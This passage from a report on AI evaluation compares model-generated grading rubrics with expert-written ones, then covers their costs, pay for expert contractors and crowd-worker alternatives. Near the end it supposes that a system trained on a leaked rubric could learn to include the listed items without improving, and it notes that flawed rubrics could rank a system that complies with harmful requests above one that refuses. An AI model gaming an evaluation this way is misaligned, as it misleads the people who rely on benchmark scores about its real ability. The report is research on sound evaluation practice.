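| Missing | 17 (7.0%) | 137 (38.0%) |
| Conflicting | 5 (2.1%) | 8 (2.2%) |
| Total | 242 | 361 |

Counting partial matches, the generated rubrics covered nearly everything the maintainers had asked for. They also included 137 extra criteria, 76 of which were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as a ban on invented commands. After finishing their own rubrics, experts looked at the generated ones and often agreed with criteria they had not thought of. The builders describe this follow-up as qualitative and limited in scale, so it doesn't show how many of the other 61 criteria were worthwhile.

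Experts miss some errors that such a pipeline can find. The generated rubrics exposed critical errors in human-written documentation that the projects had already accepted. In one case, a stray slash made a deployment command fail. In another, the instructions stored a password in one place and had the program look for it elsewhere.

The builders scored the same answers with both kinds of rubric. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.755 and put 85.0% of pairs of answers to the same task in the same order. Disagreement on the other 15% may partly reflect the maintainers' individual tastes, since only one maintainer reviewed each task, and some cared most about style while others cared about how the pages were organised. Writing one rubric took a maintainer roughly 30 to 60 minutes, which is one reason the builders chose to generate the rest.

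### Experts who write separate rubrics

A generated rubric may differ from an expert's judgment no more than a colleague's rubric would. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) measured both differences. Its benchmark has 615 questions from business-school case studies. The teaching material for each case includes an expert's solution, which a model turned into a checklist of equally weighted criteria.

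Three people with experience grading business cases worked on the same ten questions. Each read the case, the question and the expert's solution, wrote a rubric, and used it to grade a model's answer. They saw the generated rubric and the LLM judge's score only after they had finished grading.

Their rubrics had an average of 10.7 criteria, and two rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. Two graders' scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time. A grader's score was that close to the automated score 40% of the time. Ten questions with three graders give 30 comparisons of each kind, so the difference amounts to about two comparisons. The sample is too small to show whether scores from the generated rubrics differed more from the graders' scores than the graders' scores differed from one another.

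In one case, the three graders' scores for the same answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Each grader had used their own rubric, so the range reflects differences both in the criteria and in how the graders applied them. All three had first read the same model solution, which probably made their rubrics more alike and reduced their disagreement.

This is a problem for any benchmark that treats one expert's rubric as the correct standard, because a generated rubric that matched one of these graders perfectly would have been badly wrong according to another. In RubricBench, a senior reviewer reconciled the annotators' versions, so its human rubrics are a better standard than one person's draft, though they may leave out good criteria that only one annotator thought of.

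### Different measures, different answers

These results look contradictory, but the studies asked different things of the generated rubrics.

| Source | What the generated rubric had to match | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RubricBench* | The preferred answer in hard pairs | 47–60% | 73–85% with human rubrics |
| *RubricBench* | Human criteria, strictly matched | 26–54% | – |
| *DoGBench* | Maintainers' criteria, including partial matches | 90.9% | – |
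| *DoGBench* | The order of answers under maintainers' rubrics | 85.0% of pairs | – |
| Shah and colleagues | The order of notes under a clinician's rubric | Tau of 0.34–0.46 | 0.38–0.57 between clinicians |
| Patel and colleagues | A grader's score, within ten points | 40% | 46.7% between graders |

The largest contrast is in coverage. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26 to 54% of the human criteria in *RubricBench*, while the figure in *DoGBench* was 90.9%. Part of the difference comes from how RubricBench counted matches. A generated criterion had to accept and reject practically the same answers as the human one, so a partial match counted as a miss. The rest probably comes from the method and the task. A model that can run the software can use it to find out what readers need, while a model that sees only a short prompt has to guess what an expert would want.

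RubricBench found that 54 to 76% of generated criteria had no human match, and it calls this share the "hallucination rate". The name is misleading because some unmatched criteria are sound points that the annotators left out, as the maintainers' agreement with criteria they had missed shows. RubricBench does offer other evidence that many are poor. In a separate comparison, 13.7% of generated criteria were strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of human ones. RIFT counted whole rubrics instead and found rigid criteria more often in those written by experts, so which kind is stricter may depend on the task and the way of counting.

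Good coverage doesn't guarantee similar scores. In *DoGBench*, a task had about 16 generated criteria on average, and nine or ten of them matched something in the maintainer's rubric. An answer that met all the matched criteria and none of the extra ones would score about 60% under the generated rubric, but perhaps over 90% under the maintainer's. If every answer misses the same extra criteria, their ranking stays the same. A company that only wants to know which system is better could then use either rubric, but a company that requires a score of 80% before release would reach different decisions depending on which rubric it used.

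None of these comparisons directly tests whether replacing expert rubrics with generated ones changes the final ranking of AI systems. If the errors in generated rubrics are random, averaging over many tasks should reduce their effect on the ranking. For example, if generated rubrics have a 71% chance of putting two systems in the experts' order on each task (a tau of 0.42), they would almost certainly match the experts' order on most of 100 independent tasks.

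If rubric errors all favor the same kind of response, averaging over more tasks makes a wrong ranking more certain. On RubricBench's safety pairs, generated rubrics led Gemini-3-Flash to the wrong answer about three times out of four. A benchmark using rubrics like these would rank a system that complies with harmful requests above one that refuses. Those pairs were unusually misleading, but the same could happen to a lesser extent in any field where the best response is to question the request. An expert could look for this pattern by reading even a small sample of generated rubrics.

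Agreement on single criteria shows whether the criteria are clear, not whether they are the right ones. The drop in agreement in the expansion experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would choose the wrong points.

### Anchoring

Many benchmark builders have experts edit a rubric drafted by a model, hoping to combine the model's low cost with the expert's judgment. The main objection is that the draft can anchor the expert. A banker who would have given a criterion a weight of +10 may see +6 in the draft and settle on +7. An expert given a list of 15 plausible criteria may also check those 15 instead of asking what is missing.

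A draft's influence isn't always harmful. When the maintainers accepted generated criteria they had overlooked, they may have recognized something important, or the draft may have made a minor point seem important. Their acceptance alone doesn't show which happened.

The business-school study shows why acceptance is weak evidence. The graders rated every generated rubric they assessed as acceptable or mainly acceptable, even though most of their own scores differed from the automated score by more than ten points. After comparing the scores, they preferred the automated one or considered the two equivalent in 74% of cases. If Patel and colleagues had only asked the graders to review the rubrics, they would have found unanimous approval and missed the disagreements over scores.

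All the graders had written their own rubrics first, so this was not a test of anchoring. The experiments by Sharma and colleagues don't measure it either. The closest evidence is still Nagl's point that people who grade an exam second agree more with the earlier grade when they have seen it.

The clinical study came close to the right design, because clinicians could start from an empty rubric or a pre-filled one, but Shah and colleagues don't compare the two groups. A fair test would also assign the starting point at random, since clinicians who chose the pre-filled rubric might have been busier or less confident than the others.

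A test with planted faults would be more informative. For the finance director's prompt, one group of bankers would write a rubric from scratch. A second group would edit a draft that the researchers had altered by removing the advice to contact the bank and adding a plausible but wrong criterion. If 90% of the first group included the advice but only 60% of the second restored it, the draft would have lowered coverage of that advice by 30 percentage points. The researchers would also measure how many in the second group left the wrong criterion in place. A third group could edit a sound draft, to show how much a good one helps.

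### The order of hybrid work

Hybrid rubrics differ in when experts first contribute. In Xpertbench, experts can rewrite anything in the model's first draft, but they start from that draft's framing of the task. MedDialogRubrics involves experts even later, when they vote on criteria, which saves them time but means they cannot add a missing question.

Other projects start with the expert.

| Expert's first contribution | Model's job | Main weakness |
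|---|---|---|
| Comments on several answers (*DoGBench*'s maintainers) | Turn the comments into criteria for the expert to edit | The expert may overlook what no answer contains |
| A full solution (Patel and colleagues) | Turn the solution into a checklist | Other good solutions may lose points |
| A finished rubric (Sharma and colleagues' experiment) | Expand each criterion | The standard may change |

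In the first two of these, the model rewrites known requirements as criteria, which it does comparatively well. The expert has already decided what matters, so the model has less influence over what the rubric prioritizes. Experts still have to check the result, since a model may turn a passing remark into a requirement.

In RubricBench, two human criteria were enough to give Gemini-3-Flash most of the benefit of a human rubric. This suggests that an expert with little time could write the few essential criteria, let a model propose the rest, and then accept or reject its proposals. However, the two criteria came from rubrics that several people had reviewed, and an expert's hurried notes may be less reliable.

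Giving a model some human guidance is not enough by itself. CheckEval, which starts from general criteria written by people, recovered the largest share of the annotators' criteria (53.8%) among the five methods in *RubricBench*. Yet with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, it picked the preferred answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a method without such guidance. General criteria such as accuracy or relevance don't specify which facts matter for a particular prompt.

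Shah and colleagues instead propose using generated rubrics to test every new version of a system across many cases, and clinicians' rubrics to check that the generated ones still agree with expert judgment. This makes sense for a company that changes its software every week. The paper's data suggest that the check has to include notes of clearly different quality, because clinicians agree too little on uniformly good notes to provide a firm standard.

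### Commercial interests

Some of the researchers work for companies with a financial interest in the results. Most of the researchers on Sharma's team are at Scale AI, whose data-labelling business benefits if customers believe that only experts can write good rubrics. The expansion experiment supports that belief, but its instructions made it unusually easy for the model to get the task wrong.

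Canvas Medical makes Hyperscribe, employs or contracts four of the clinical paper's authors, and paid for the clinicians' work. It gains from cheap evaluation and from high scores for its product, which is a further reason to want independent confirmation that the generated rubrics improved. Two of *DoGBench*'s five authors are affiliated with Promptless, which builds documentation agents and so has an interest in how they are evaluated.

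The other two comparisons have less obvious conflicts of interest. Tencent develops language models and would gain from better automatic rubrics, but RubricBench's results are unfavourable to such rubrics. Patel and colleagues declare no competing interests. Snorkel AI, another data company, helped produce RIFT and JudgmentBench, two of the more critical studies of expert rubrics.

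## Cost, and the comparison with crowd workers

Expert rubrics are expensive because several professionals each spend hours on every task. Chen and colleagues call this cost the method's fundamental limitation and the direct motive for generating rubrics automatically. One of their examples is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or about 185 per physician.

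### The cost of one task

The cost of a task is the sum of three people's hours, each multiplied by that person's hourly rate:

cost = (author's hours × rate) + (reviewer's hours × rate) + (adjudicator's hours × rate)

The hours include every round of revision. An illustrative budget at $100 an hour for everyone could look like this:

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Author drafts the prompt and rubric | 4 | $400 |
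| Reviewer checks the draft and the revision | 2 | $200 |
| Author revises | 1 | $100 |
| Adjudicator settles the final text | 1 | $100 |
| Total | 8 | $800 |

A benchmark of 200 such tasks costs $160,000. If each rubric has 20 criteria, each criterion costs $40. At that price, HealthBench's criteria would have cost about $1.9 million.

Revision time is easy to underestimate. In *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks with around 15 to 60 criteria each, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. At that rate, a rubric of 20 criteria would have about eight to revise, and the budgeted hour of revision would give the author about seven minutes for each. If the author and the reviewer both need another hour for a second round, the task costs $1,000.

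The budget also leaves out training and rejected work. *ProfBench* allows each expert to contribute at most five tasks, which keeps the prompts varied but spreads the cost of recruiting and training each expert over few tasks. A paid eight-hour day of training, like the one the bankers had for BankerToolBench, would add $160 to each of five tasks. *OfficeTown* kept 406 of its 1,051 candidate tasks. If every candidate had cost $800, each task in the final benchmark would have cost about $2,070. Builders can avoid much of the cost of rejected work by rejecting weak ideas before anyone writes a rubric for them.

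### Hours in two published benchmarks

Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours of human work on ResearchRubrics, or about 28 hours for each of its 101 prompts. They don't break the total down, so it may include grading 303 reports as well as the writing and review. If grading a report takes an hour, one annotator per report would account for about 300 hours and leave 25 per prompt, while three per report would account for about 900 hours and leave 19 per prompt. Either way, the time left per prompt is well above the eight hours in the budget, perhaps because an author has to research a broad question before writing criteria for it.

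Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PLAWBENCH*, report a much lower figure, three expert hours per question. Their benchmark has 850 questions on Chinese legal practice and about 12,500 rubric items. The 39 contributors are practising lawyers and doctoral candidates who have passed China's national legal qualification exam. One drafts the facts and a reference answer, a second reviews the draft blind, and senior experts settle remaining disputes. Professors from two universities then audited a random 20% of the cases.

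| | ResearchRubrics | PLawBench | Illustrative budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 101 | 850 | 200 |
| Total hours | Over 2,800 | About 2,550 | 1,600 |
| Hours per task | 28 | 3 | 8 |
| Criteria per task | 26 | 15 | 20 |
| Minutes per criterion | 65 | 12 | 24 |

These figures don't show that the Chinese lawyers worked five times as fast. They started from court judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases, so they didn't have to invent the facts. They also had a common framework for each type of task. For case analysis, every rubric has points for the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes, and the expert fills in the details. ResearchRubrics has no such template, and its prompts range from apartment hunting to philosophy.

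The criteria differ in size too. A sample PLawBench rubric on copyright gives ten points for one step of reasoning that covers four requirements for a protected work. ResearchRubrics might list these as four criteria. Splitting a criterion in two lowers the cost per criterion without making the rubric cover anything new, so cost per task is safer to compare. It is also unclear whether the three hours include the senior experts' decisions and the professors' audit.

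Benchmarks that take similar numbers of hours can have very different labour costs. Shi and colleagues estimate theirs at more than 100 yuan (roughly $14) per question, which they consider consistent with current industry rates. At that minimum, the whole benchmark would have cost about $12,000 in labour, or about $5 an hour if the payment covers all three hours spent on a question. ResearchRubrics doesn't report what its experts were paid, but at $100 an hour its 2,800 hours would cost $280,000.

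### Pay for expert contributors

Many builders find experts through companies that recruit professionals as contractors. One of the largest is Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023. Its website lists an average rate of $86 an hour and total payments of about $2 million a day, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor said it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them in the United States.

At $86 an hour, $2 million a day pays for about 23,000 hours of work, or an average of around five hours a week for each of 30,000 contractors. Some work 40 hours or more, so many others must work very little or be between projects.

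Pay also varies widely around the average. Fortune found Mercor advertisements offering from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Some specialists earn $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. The listing is for current or recent Master's students, or people with a Bachelor's degree and two to three years of experience. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* offers $80 to $90 an hour for a geophysicist to design and review benchmarks on mineral exploration.

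Pay can depend as much on the platform as on the profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers advertisements open to US residents on 4 December 2026, puts the median rate for law, medicine and finance at $24 on the lowest-paying platform and $300 on the highest. AITraining.jobs is a commercial job board, and advertised rates aren't necessarily what people earn. The category also includes work other than rubric writing.

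| Rate per hour | Cost of 200 tasks at eight hours each |
|---|---|
| $24 (lowest platform median for law, medicine and finance) | $38,400 |
| $50–60 (generalist at Mercor) | $80,000–96,000 |
| $86 (Mercor's stated average) | $137,600 |
| $150 (top of the range for finance experts at Mercor) | $240,000 |
| $300 (highest platform median for law, medicine and finance) | $480,000 |

A builder who hires through a platform will usually also pay for recruitment and management.

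Paying different rates for different roles can save money, but the saving depends on how much of the cheaper authors' work the specialists have to redo. Suppose a generalist at $55 an hour drafts and revises, a specialist at $100 reviews, and a senior specialist at $150 adjudicates. With the hours in the budget, the task costs $275 + $200 + $150 = $625 instead of $800. If the draft needs a second round, with another hour each from the generalist and the reviewer, the cost rises to $780 and the saving falls from $175 to $20.

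The hourly rate also leaves out the insecurity of the work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news feature, describes a former content marketer whom it calls Katya. She joined several hundred people on a Mercor project who wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. The project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. When Mercor next offered her work, on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. One person's story can't show how common this is, but people who work this way will probably miss more faults, and when a team disbands, its knowledge of the drafting rules is lost.

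### Spreading the cost over many systems

A builder pays for a rubric once and can use it to test any number of AI systems. The cost per system is

cost per system = (cost of all tasks ÷ number of systems) + cost of running the judge

The illustrative benchmark has 4,000 criteria, so testing one system takes 4,000 verdicts. At an assumed 2.5 cents each, the judge costs $100 per system. Including a share of the cost of producing the rubrics, the total per system is $16,100 with ten systems and $1,700 with 100. If experts instead spent an hour grading each of the 200 answers, at $100 an hour, each system would cost $20,000 no matter how many were tested. Rubrics are cheaper overall once nine systems are tested.

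In the clinical study by Shah and colleagues, each rubric cost about $56 and was used to score 70 notes, or about 80 cents a note. The company can also test a small software change without waiting for a clinician to be free.

This saving lasts only as long as the rubric distinguishes between systems. In the last three versions of the clinical software, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%, so those rubrics could not measure any further improvement in the notes with perfect scores. This is called saturation. If the illustrative benchmark saturates after 50 systems instead of 150, its writing cost per system is $3,200 instead of about $1,070. Shi and colleagues expect PLawBench scores to rise as models improve, and plan to keep testing new models.

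A benchmark can also lose its value if its content leaks into the training data of the systems it tests, a risk Sharma and colleagues mention for static benchmarks in general. They have published ResearchRubrics' prompts, rubrics and evaluation code, which lets others check their work but makes leakage more likely. A leaked rubric does more damage than a leaked prompt because it lists exactly what earns points. A system trained on it could learn to include the listed items without getting better at research.

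Builders can keep some tasks private, but then outsiders can't find faults in those rubrics. They can also replace tasks regularly, but replacing a fifth of the 200 tasks each year would cost $32,000. Legal rubrics need maintenance even if no tasks leak. Shi and colleagues found that several models cited repealed statutes, and a rubric written before a reform can also cite repealed law. A criterion that names the old provision would reward the outdated answer until an expert corrected the criterion.

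### Several non-experts in place of one expert

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online marketplaces, cost much less than professionals. Researchers have used them since the 2000s, mostly to label existing texts. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested how well workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace could replace experts on five simple language tasks. They paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels, ten per item.

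In one task, non-experts rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. Snow and colleagues measured how closely one expert's ratings correlated with the average of the others, then averaged the ratings of more and more non-experts until that average correlated with the experts' ratings at least as closely.

| Rating | One expert | Average of ten non-experts | Non-experts needed to match one expert |
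|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | More than 10 |
| All seven ratings | 0.603 | 0.694 | 4 |

On average, four non-experts were enough to match one expert, although even ten fell short on fear. In another task, workers decided whether "president" in a sentence meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. Their majority vote differed from the experts' answer on only one of 177 sentences. The workers were right about that sentence, in which the experts' key had listed the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

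Averaging works here because the workers already know what anger is and what a president does. Their mistakes come from haste, carelessness or a different use of the scale, and these partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula describes the effect. If the ratings of a single person have reliability *r*, the average of *n* such people has reliability

*nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For the 17 law professors in Nagl's review, this gives (17 × 0.58) ÷ (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 0.96, which matches the reliability of their average grade. But the formula only predicts how consistent an average will be. If all 17 professors had misunderstood the same rule, their average would have been wrong but just as reliable.

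### Crowd writers with expert feedback

Writing a good test question is harder than labelling a headline. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran a randomized trial of ways to get better questions from crowd workers. The workers read a short passage and wrote two multiple-choice questions about it, each with four options. Nangia and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of four protocols:

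- They wrote questions from the instructions alone.
- They also explained what made each question difficult.
- They went through training and three trial rounds, with feedback from experts after each.
- They went through the same training and rounds, but other crowd workers took over the feedback after the first round.

In the third protocol, three experts scored a sample of each worker's questions for clarity, difficulty, creativity and plausible wrong options. Workers received feedback, and only the better ones continued. Of the 150 people who completed the training in the two feedback protocols, 20% reached the final round.

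Nangia and colleagues measured question quality by the gap between human and model accuracy. A large gap means the questions are clear to people but hard for the model. The table covers only questions on which all the human answers used for the comparison agreed.

| Protocol | Cost per question | Gap with RoBERTa | Gap with UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | $1.75 | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
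| Written explanations | $2.00 | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Feedback from crowd workers | $5.00 | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Feedback from experts | $3.76, or $4.23 with the experts' time | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap. Feedback from crowd workers cost more, because five of them had to assess each question, and it worked less well. The experts also agreed much more about question quality (0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) than the crowd workers did (0.33). In the protocol with crowd feedback, the questions improved most between the first and second trial rounds, the only point when experts gave the feedback. Asking for explanations didn't help, and about half of a sample of the explanations were copies or near-copies of others.

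The result is less clear when the ambiguous questions are included. Human answers were unanimous on 58% of the questions from the expert protocol and 71% of those written from instructions alone. On the full sample, the gap with UnifiedQA was slightly smaller for the expert protocol (3.0 points) than for plain instructions (3.3). Some of the added difficulty therefore came from less clear questions. The models are also long outdated, so the size of the gaps no longer means much, and the comparison between expert and crowd feedback is more useful today.

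Most of the extra cost was for training, which doesn't increase with the number of questions. After training, a question in the expert protocol cost $1.75, the same as without any feedback. The extra $2.48 per question comes to about $3,900 over 1,580 questions. If the same writers had produced 10,000 questions, training and expert time would have added 39 cents to each.

The experts in this trial were language researchers who knew what makes a good test question. They weren't specialists in the subjects of the passages and didn't need to be, because each passage contained everything required to write and answer a question. The trial is good evidence that expert reviewers can improve the work of cheaper authors who have the necessary facts in front of them. It doesn't show that the same reviewers could turn a layperson's draft into a sound rubric for a tax memo.

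### Missing knowledge

A majority vote among crowd workers, like one among experts, removes independent mistakes but not shared ones. If a common misconception lowers each worker's chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly to 30%, a majority of nine is right only 10% of the time, and a larger crowd would be right even less often.

When criteria have to be written, someone also has to think of them. In the finance director's case, an expert might ask how the loan agreement defines EBITDA. If one crowd worker in 100 would think of this, the chance that at least one of ten workers includes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. A vote would then probably remove it, because the other nine wouldn't see why it mattered. Without a vote, it would stay on the list, but so would every mistaken suggestion from the ten workers. GPQA's non-experts could search the web and still scored low, so searching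 doesn't reliably make up for missing expertise.

An expert could pick out the good criteria from the lists, but this uses up most of the saving. Ten workers who each spend an hour at $15, the minimum rate that Nangia and colleagues aimed for, cost $150. If an expert at $100 an hour needs two hours to check and merge their lists, the draft costs $350, compared with $400 if the expert writes it alone. The expert would also have to notice anything all ten workers had missed.

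No recent published experiment seems to have had crowd workers and professionals write criteria for the same prompts. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compares models with experts on specialised labelling tasks but leaves out crowd workers because they might lack the necessary expertise, a reasonable assumption that the study doesn't test. The closest comparison is FrontierFinance's, between a finance professional's rubric and a layperson's short guide, which probably makes the rubric look better than it should.

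The contributors to ResearchRubrics fall between crowd workers and professionals, and nobody has compared their rubrics with those of specialists either. For a prompt about choosing an apartment, a crowd worker who has recently moved may know as much as a ResearchRubrics contributor.

Crowd workers may be better than professionals at writing some prompts. Shi and colleagues wanted questions that sound like they came from real clients, who leave out important facts, misuse legal terms and are often upset. Lawyers had to adapt real cases to imitate this. People without legal training could describe such problems in their own words, and a lawyer would then need to check that the story contains a real legal problem and write the criteria.

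People without a professional background can also grade answers if the criteria contain the facts they need. A grader doesn't have to know how to calculate a debt ratio to check whether an answer gives it as 3.6. The trained annotators in FrontierFinance did this well, though with a finance analyst's help. For this kind of work, several cheap graders per answer can reduce careless mistakes, as they did with the headlines. But graders need to know the law themselves if they have to judge whether a legal argument is persuasive.
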